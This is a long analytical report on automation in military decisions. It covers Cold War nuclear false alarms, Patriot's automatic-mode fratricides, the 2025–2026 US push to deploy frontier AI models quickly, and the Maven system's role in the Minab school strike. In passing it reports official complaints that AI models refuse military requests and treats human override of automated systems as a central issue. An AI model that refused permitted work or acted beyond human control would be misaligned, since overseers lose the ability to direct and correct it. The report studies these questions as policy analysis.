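Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post for nuclear war had taken off, the latter without the president. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, says that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert (Kimball, 2019), but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so.

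Brown was reassured by how quickly people had caught the mistake, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alerts. These reactions appear in documents that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) made public. NORAD never reproduced exactly how the test data had reached the live screens, but it built a separate test centre for $16 million to prevent this from happening again.

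### A faulty chip and a message full of zeros

The next false alarms, in May and June 1980, came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers that appeared at the other command posts.

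On 28 May 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at a backup command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert. The alarm on 3 June lasted more than half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the sequence below from official documents, which disagree on some details.

| Minutes after first alarm | What the screens showed | What people did |
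|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2 | SAC: missiles still showing | SAC sent bomber crews to start their engines |
| 4 | SAC: clear | Crews stopped engines but stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, soon after: 220 land-based missiles that had already landed | Pentagon duty officer called a conference of command posts |
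| 24 | | Duty officer brought in more senior commanders |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 32 | | Conference ended |

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated the episode for the US Senate. Air Force staff told them that the command posts had judged the warning false within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the computer's error and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war.

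Podvig is less reassured. If everyone thought the warning was false, it is hard to see why the duty officer brought in higher-ranking commanders ten minutes after calling the first conference. Hart and Goldwater were told that this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But it also triggered the next set of precautions, including the take-off of the Pacific Command aircraft.

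NORAD then ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned. A software change meant to catch the error did not catch it immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again, although NORAD already knew that the equipment was producing false data. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one.

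NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a screen showing the messages it was sending to other command posts. SAC had previously instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told the officer to compare NORAD's warnings with sensor data first under most conditions.

In a well-known story from these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack. A minute before Brzezinski was due to phone the president, the aide called again to say the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because the June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m.

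### Sunlight on the clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. A Soviet satellite system had reported the launch of an American missile, and it soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, had to decide whether the warning was real.

The Soviet Union had built the new satellites to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes with ground radars to about 30. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

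In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the satellite probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Its designers had it view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural background light. But that night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line, which can happen near the autumn equinox. High clouds above the base could then have reflected light as bright as a missile's exhaust. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite in 1984 to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

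Petrov believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with just five missiles. If the clouds had produced 200 false launches, as the American computers had, he would have lost his main reason for doubt. He had also worked on the system's software and did not trust the satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later, so at first Petrov had to rely mainly on his own judgement.

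Petrov's centre only checked satellite warnings before more senior commanders acted on them, and Soviet plans at the time were to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war therefore goes too far, though he did not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack. He later said that investigators had tried to blame him for the incident instead of admitting that the equipment had been rushed into service.

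### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and that the system detects 99% of attacks. Over 10 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect about 99 of them. It would also produce about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only about 1% (99 out of 10,099).

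Checking a second sensor is very useful if it fails independently of the first. If an equally accurate second sensor also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 91%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. This is why the absence of satellite and radar detections in 1979 and 1980 was such strong evidence that the warnings were false.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If officers think the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm raises it to about 50%. In a crisis, when an attack seems more likely, they have more reason to believe an alarm, even if the equipment is no more reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American false alarms could have had worse results during serious tension with Moscow.

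Hart and Goldwater found that in 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents between October 1979 and June 1980 led to a conference with more senior commanders, and none was an attack. Two were the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980, and the other two were an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch. Making the sensors less sensitive would have reduced the number of alarms, but NORAD would have been more likely to miss a real attack.

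Officers caught all four serious false alarms, one in 1979, two in 1980 and one in 1983, but four cases are too few to show that human checks work reliably. If people missed one false alarm in 20, they would still have about an 81% chance of catching all four.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot also had to pick out a few real attacks from much harmless activity. During the 30 days of major fighting in Iraq in 2003, it engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged that Patriot had destroyed at least eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the task force called this part of Patriot's performance a substantial success.

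Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 missions. By that measure it rarely made mistakes, but there were so few enemy missiles that friendly aircraft made up two of its 11 targets.

Patriot's two main operating modes are semi-automatic, in which it cannot fire until a person authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017). Patriot operated much lower, where friendly aircraft were common and the system was more likely to misidentify what it detected.

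When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed during the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army began using Patriot against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control every step of the response. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though unconfirmed reports described near misses. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. He warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

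Patriot's failures in 2003 came after 19 years in service, when the Army was using it in a role and a mode that it had not originally planned. The system's success in one war had given the Army little evidence of how it would behave in the next. A break-in period can apparently start again when an organisation changes what it uses a system for.

### Two aircraft, two kinds of mistake

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight towards the battery. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

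The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found several contributing causes:

- **Classification rules:** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were therefore very broad. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have.
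- **Identification:** The Tornado carried a device that was supposed to identify it as friendly, but the device had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for an alternative identification signal.
- **Communications:** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a limited picture of nearby air traffic.
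- **Training:** The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they thought a missile was coming towards them, so waiting would have seemed extremely risky, and they followed their rules for self-defence.

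After this accident, commanders tried to give people more control. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone had to make them ready before the system could fire. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. It destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

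The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The new safeguard depended on people remembering that an order to get ready was now also an order to fire. An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

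In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile system.

The Defense Science Board's task force identified three wider problems. The military's main system for identifying friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's automatic procedures did not suit a war with so many friendly aircraft. The identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army therefore knew about one of the most important ways Patriot could fail, but used it without an adequate fix.

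### What carries over to AI

People kept the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 from escalating partly because they had time and other evidence. American officers could check data that came directly from the sensors, and Petrov knew enough about the satellites to distrust them. Sending crews to their bombers was also easy to reverse, and launching a nuclear attack would have required many more decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to act, little outside information, and training that encouraged automation bias. With the F-18, nobody made a deliberate decision to fire. Whether a person can correct an AI system is likely to depend on the same conditions.

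These older systems followed rules that people had written. After the Tornado accident, investigators could find the rule that was too broad and recommend changing it, whereas an opaque neural network has no such rule to find. But faults in the older systems could also be hard to diagnose. Engineers never reproduced the exact fault of November 1979, and Brown told Carter that the chip they suspected in 1980 would not fail again when they tested it.

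AI errors may also be harder to recognise. In 1980, the chip produced numbers that contradicted each other, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. An AI system that summarised the military situation could make a much more plausible mistake. Podvig asks readers to imagine such a system in place of the screen at SAC. Officers could still call NORAD, but this might not help if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its assessment.

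AI could also leave officers without independent evidence. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors' own data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through the part of NORAD's system that had failed. If one AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single fault could make the two appear to agree. In the example above, officers would then think the chance of attack was 91% when the evidence supported only 1%.

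A crew that stops to check each target may avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft but be too slow to stop a real missile. The task force recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. The Army needed a system that could move between operator control and automatic operation as conditions changed. Hawley mainly criticised Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence what it did.

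## How the US and Chinese armed forces sped up AI adoption, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense, cut the staff of the department's independent weapons-testing office by more than half. In January 2026 he told the armed forces to prepare to put new commercial AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were meanwhile buying systems built on Chinese language models, though they publish much less than the US does about how they test or use them.

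### What the American documents order

President Trump began with military purchasing in general. His April 2025 executive order, *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base*, directed the Department of Defense to prefer commercial products, cut duplicate approvals and encourage purchasing staff to take "measured and calculated risks".

The administration's AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", followed in July. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's aim as American supremacy in the race with China. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the plan calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" while ensuring their use of it is "secure and reliable". It also proposes better ways of evaluating AI and research on making it more robust.

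Hegseth issued the most specific orders on 9 January 2026 in his AI strategy, usually called the Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, was to become an "AI-first" force. He launched seven "pace-setting projects" and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. One project, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

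On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum and extended the push for faster AI adoption to the intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. That fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis, but assurance is one of its four pillars. Trump required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", ordered a yearly review of the rules on autonomous weapons, and gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

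For a policy so often explained by competition with China, these documents refer to China surprisingly little:

| Document | How it refers to rivals |
|---|---|
| Acquisition order, April 2025 | Names no rival |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Aims to "counter Chinese influence" in international AI bodies |
| Acceleration Strategy, January 2026 | "our adversaries", "the AI arms race" |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | "our competitors", "adversaries and strategic competitors" |

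In NSPM-11, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gives no example. Both the strategy and NSPM-11 provide for classified annexes, which may be more specific.

### The 30-day rule and the Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth's rule applies to frontier models, the most capable ones that leading companies sell. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be in use "within 30 days of public release", and to make this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The rule does not oblige every unit to switch models within that time.

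*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the most detailed public criticism of the policy, attributes a one-month mandate to NSPM-11 as well. In the memorandum, Trump asked for advanced models "without delay" and gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures, but he set no one-month deadline.

Thirty days is very short by the department's standards. Before software can run on a military network, officials must certify that it is secure, which Kane and Chaudhry say can take 12 to 18 months. If a company releases a new model every three months, a model that waits a year for approval is four releases behind when staff first use it. The department can avoid this delay by approving a supplier's updates in advance, accepting another agency's approval, or dropping requirements.

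Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. His list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules. In a speech reported by the US Air Force's Air University, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board cannot waive tests that Congress requires. But the watchdog group POGO says the testing office's legal duty covers major programmes, meaning those that exceed a certain cost or that officials designate as major. A subscription to a language model may meet neither condition, in which case its testing would depend on internal rules that the board can waive. Kane and Chaudhry do not name a test that the board has waived.

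Hegseth justified all this by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk. He may partly have been thinking of models that refuse military requests or show a political slant, both of which he criticised later in the strategy. On a broader reading, he was accepting premature deployment as the lesser risk, whether the system summarises documents or helps to plan strikes.

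### Who is left to do the testing

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). He also ended its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The expected saving was $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). According to Kane and Chaudhry, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to AI models that change every few months.

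Much of the work of checking AI falls to a different unit, the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the division in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department had also not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

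GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, four had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The department has at least 378 uses of AI, so these ten cannot show how common the gaps are.

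The department's checks on AI were already incomplete when Hegseth ordered it to move faster under the Acceleration Strategy. GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before the strategy, and the council had stopped meeting before Trump took office. The department accepted GAO's recommendations on the council and on staffing, but officials told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation.

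The Chief Digital and AI Office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since a reorganisation in August 2025. The under secretary now also runs the Barrier Removal Board, and so is responsible both for checking AI systems and for removing whatever delays them.

The department also has more models to check. On 1 May 2026, the number of suppliers approved to provide frontier models on its most secret networks rose from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, the department would have 32 to check a year, or about one every 11 days. Using several suppliers reduces the risk of correlated failure, but each model has its own faults to find. Kane and Chaudhry say the department relies on test results that the suppliers provide.

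### How far adoption has actually gone

By June 2026 the Pentagon was claiming a 1,775% increase in AI use, according to Fortune's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). The percentage means little without the starting figure, because an office that went from four users to 75 would report the same increase. It also doesn't distinguish between staff using AI to draft emails and staff using it to choose targets.

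Some of the most ambitious work is late. The pace-setting projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by 9 July, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. However, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) covered the department's announcement of one of the projects in late June.

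An order to hurry therefore does not always lead to early deployment. But commanders had already used AI to help select targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and the department continues to expand its plans. In the autumn, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, the command's planners received near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

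### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The American company Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk. By September 2026, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

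In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval.

Both positions partly concern reliability. Commanders cannot rely on a system that its supplier may withdraw during an operation, and a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting companies decide how the armed forces may use AI, but they think the department's weak testing undermines its claim to decide alone. Changing suppliers quickly may also restart the break-in period.

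### What is known about China

Chinese leaders have announced similar ambitions in more general terms. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called for AI to support military command, wargaming and equipment, and for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and warned of a growing technological gap. The Communist Party set goals in 2020 for the PLA's centenary in 2027, including faster progress towards what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare.

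In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were leading suppliers, but many private companies and universities also won contracts.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful language model that anyone could download. An army can run such a model on its own computers without sending secrets to a supplier. In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek, though a public unveiling does not mean the vehicle had been fielded. In October Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek.

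Reuters also described a planning system from Xi'an Technological University. Its developers said it used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim, which covers the system's speed but not the accuracy of its assessments.

Chinese defence experts have published concerns about unreliable AI that closely resemble those of American critics. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of their journal articles. The experts doubted that the PLA had the data, sensors and networks that military AI needs, and they questioned whether commanders could trust systems that are hard to explain and vulnerable to attack. The articles mostly predate the wide use of large language models, and they record the views of individual officers and researchers, which may differ from PLA policy.

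Chinese scholars also follow American policy closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) described NSPM-11 less than three weeks after Trump signed it. But the paper comes from a civilian university and reveals little about how the PLA responded.

This evidence is thin. Tenders and contract notices show what military units wanted or bought, but not whether soldiers use it or how anyone tested it. Universities and arms makers have reasons to exaggerate. China also has no public equivalent of the GAO, whose auditors can count vacant posts and publish the result. The American effort may look more reckless than China's partly because outsiders can see much more of it.

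### The case for speed

Delay can lead to deaths. If the US Army had withdrawn Patriot in 2003 until engineers solved its identification problem, the troops it protected would have been exposed to Iraqi missiles.

This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new system would prevent ten deaths a month but its errors would cause four, and six more months of testing would reduce the four to one. Waiting would mean 36 more deaths, a net six for each month of delay. The tested version would save only three more lives a month than the original, so it would need a year in use to make up for the delay. If a newer model replaced it before then, the testing would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

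Adopting AI quickly may also help to prevent wars. An opponent has less reason to attack if it expects American forces to find and strike targets quickly. It may be tempted to act while a new system is still being tested. Nobody can measure deterrence well, but it is one of the main reasons for having armed forces.

Some faults will also appear only when soldiers use a system under real conditions, because no test range reproduces a real war. Hegseth wants operators to try new tools and report back "within days not years". This is sensible for low-stakes work in peacetime. The old procedures were also risky, because a year-long approval process can leave staff with outdated models that make more mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal".

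### Replies to the case for speed

Kane and Chaudhry reply mainly that the department has confused security reviews with capability evaluations. A security review checks whether software would endanger the network it runs on, while a capability evaluation tests whether the software does what its supplier claims, and how it fails. They would speed up security reviews by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the software continuously. They would never relax capability evaluations, and write that a model whose accuracy has not been demonstrated against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

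The calculation above works only if somebody knows how many deaths the system's errors would cause. If the true figure were 14 a month instead of four, fielding the system six months early would cause 24 more deaths than it prevented. The test is meant to find out which figure is right. Averages also leave out the rare error that starts or widens a war, which no number of small successes would offset.

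Kane and Chaudhry support their warning with HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are a weak guide to current performance. But the department has few independent results of its own to show that newer models are safe enough for military work.

The armed forces can learn from using AI only if someone records what went wrong. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy their systems, along with measures of how much staff use the systems and how they affect missions. He did not specifically ask for error rates, though a good measure of mission impact could include them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Militaries can also draw the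 wrong lessons from experience, as the Army did from the Patriot missile system's apparent success in 1991.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and concluded that the department could deliver weapons faster by doing more of this. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) says that requiring mature technology could also speed delivery. Kane and Chaudhry make the related point that soldiers tend not to trust or use tools they expect to fail.

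Their proposals mostly concern money and staff. They want the department to make testing capacity a separate pace-setting project, and Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federal research centres. Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but the department had missed its deadlines for all three. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but the article accepts that the military needs to adopt AI broadly.

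In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, dispute the idea that rivalry makes lower safety standards necessary. Engineers developed formal risk analysis for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and societies came to expect defence systems to meet strict limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now use talk of an arms race to replace those limits with vaguer ones, which makes it easier to sell models for military use. They call this "safety revisionism" and want AI to meet the same standards as other defence systems.

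The history supports them only in part. The Cold War produced demanding safety methods, but it also produced the missile-warning computers that the US Air Force accepted in 1979 although GAO considered them inadequate. Since rivalry is compatible with both high and low standards, it is a poor excuse for lowering them. Companies have a commercial interest in the race story, but that does not show that officials are insincere when they repeat it.

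### Does rivalry cause early deployment, or only justify it?

The pace of American military AI adoption seems to depend more on commercial releases than on what China does. The 30-day period starts when a company, usually an American one, releases a model to the public. In NSPM-11, Trump set out to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Hegseth described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. None of the three presidential and departmental orders cites a Chinese system that American forces must match by a certain date.

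The same documents also show other motives. Hegseth defended the cuts to the testing office partly as a way to save money. Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and the April 2025 order would have made sense as purchasing reform whoever the country's rivals were. China's target date of 2027 is also the centenary of its army.

Hegseth also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI, but he did not say by how much. In the simple race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a competitor with a comfortable lead can be cautious, so the strategy makes sense as a response to rivalry only if Hegseth thought the lead was slim or that losing it would be disastrous.

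Fear of China is probably a large part of why American leaders want military AI soon, and fear of American superiority helps explain Chinese ambitions. But the American choices most likely to make deployment premature include cutting the number of testers and tying deployment to companies' release dates. On the public evidence, rivalry looks more like a justification for these choices than their cause, though officials may have classified evidence that would explain the hurry. The public record on China is too sparse to support a similar judgement.

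Better relations with Beijing might leave the 30-day rule in place, because companies would keep releasing models. The United States could also fill the seven empty posts in the Responsible AI Division without an agreement with China.

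## The strike on the Minab school and the Maven targeting system, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases still listed the building as part of a military base, although it had been a school for about ten years. US commanders were using the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir, to plan their strikes. People have since argued about whether to blame the software or the people who gave it old records and did not check the result.

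### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into a program that covers most of the work between finding a target and striking it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it works, drawing partly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer:

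1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. Users ask for targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders. The system lists candidates and ranks them by importance.
3. For each target, the system proposes which unit should strike it, by what route and with which weapon.
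4. An officer reviews the proposal and approves it on the same screen.
5. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list.

Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Maven cuts this work from hours or days to minutes, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). But in February 2026, no step in the process seems to have checked whether the stored description of a site was still accurate.

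Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti describes it as a tool that quickly scans and summarises documents, and thinks language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. Klare writes that the combined system can generate and rank target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, goes furthest, crediting Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a model that summarises files on thousands of sites can influence which sites seem important. None of them explains what Claude did with the file on Minab, if it did anything.

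Claude may no longer be part of Maven. In October, after the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the department had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list.

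Officers had chosen many of the day's thousand targets long before, so the average of one every 86 seconds doesn't show how long they considered each one. Albergotti's sources say the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, on a list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Staff would normally check such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which is when the rush would have mattered most.

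Commanders value this speed because it lets them disable an enemy's forces before they recover. That is a good reason to hurry when the target is a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in an hour, but a much weaker one when it is a building that has stood in the same place for years. Iran could have moved people and equipment out of a naval base once the war began, so Central Command had some reason to strike early, but it could have checked the compound weeks before.

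Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

### How the school stayed in the target database

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall appearing between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school was still less than 100 yards from the naval site.

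The change to the building was visible from above. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises an investigation that Bloomberg published in September. Bloomberg found that builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and that a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared on Google Maps, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes its website.

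One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database that officers use to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, and nobody corrected the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, so the department knew that its records were unreliable, much as the Army had known before 2003 that Patriot struggled to identify friendly aircraft.

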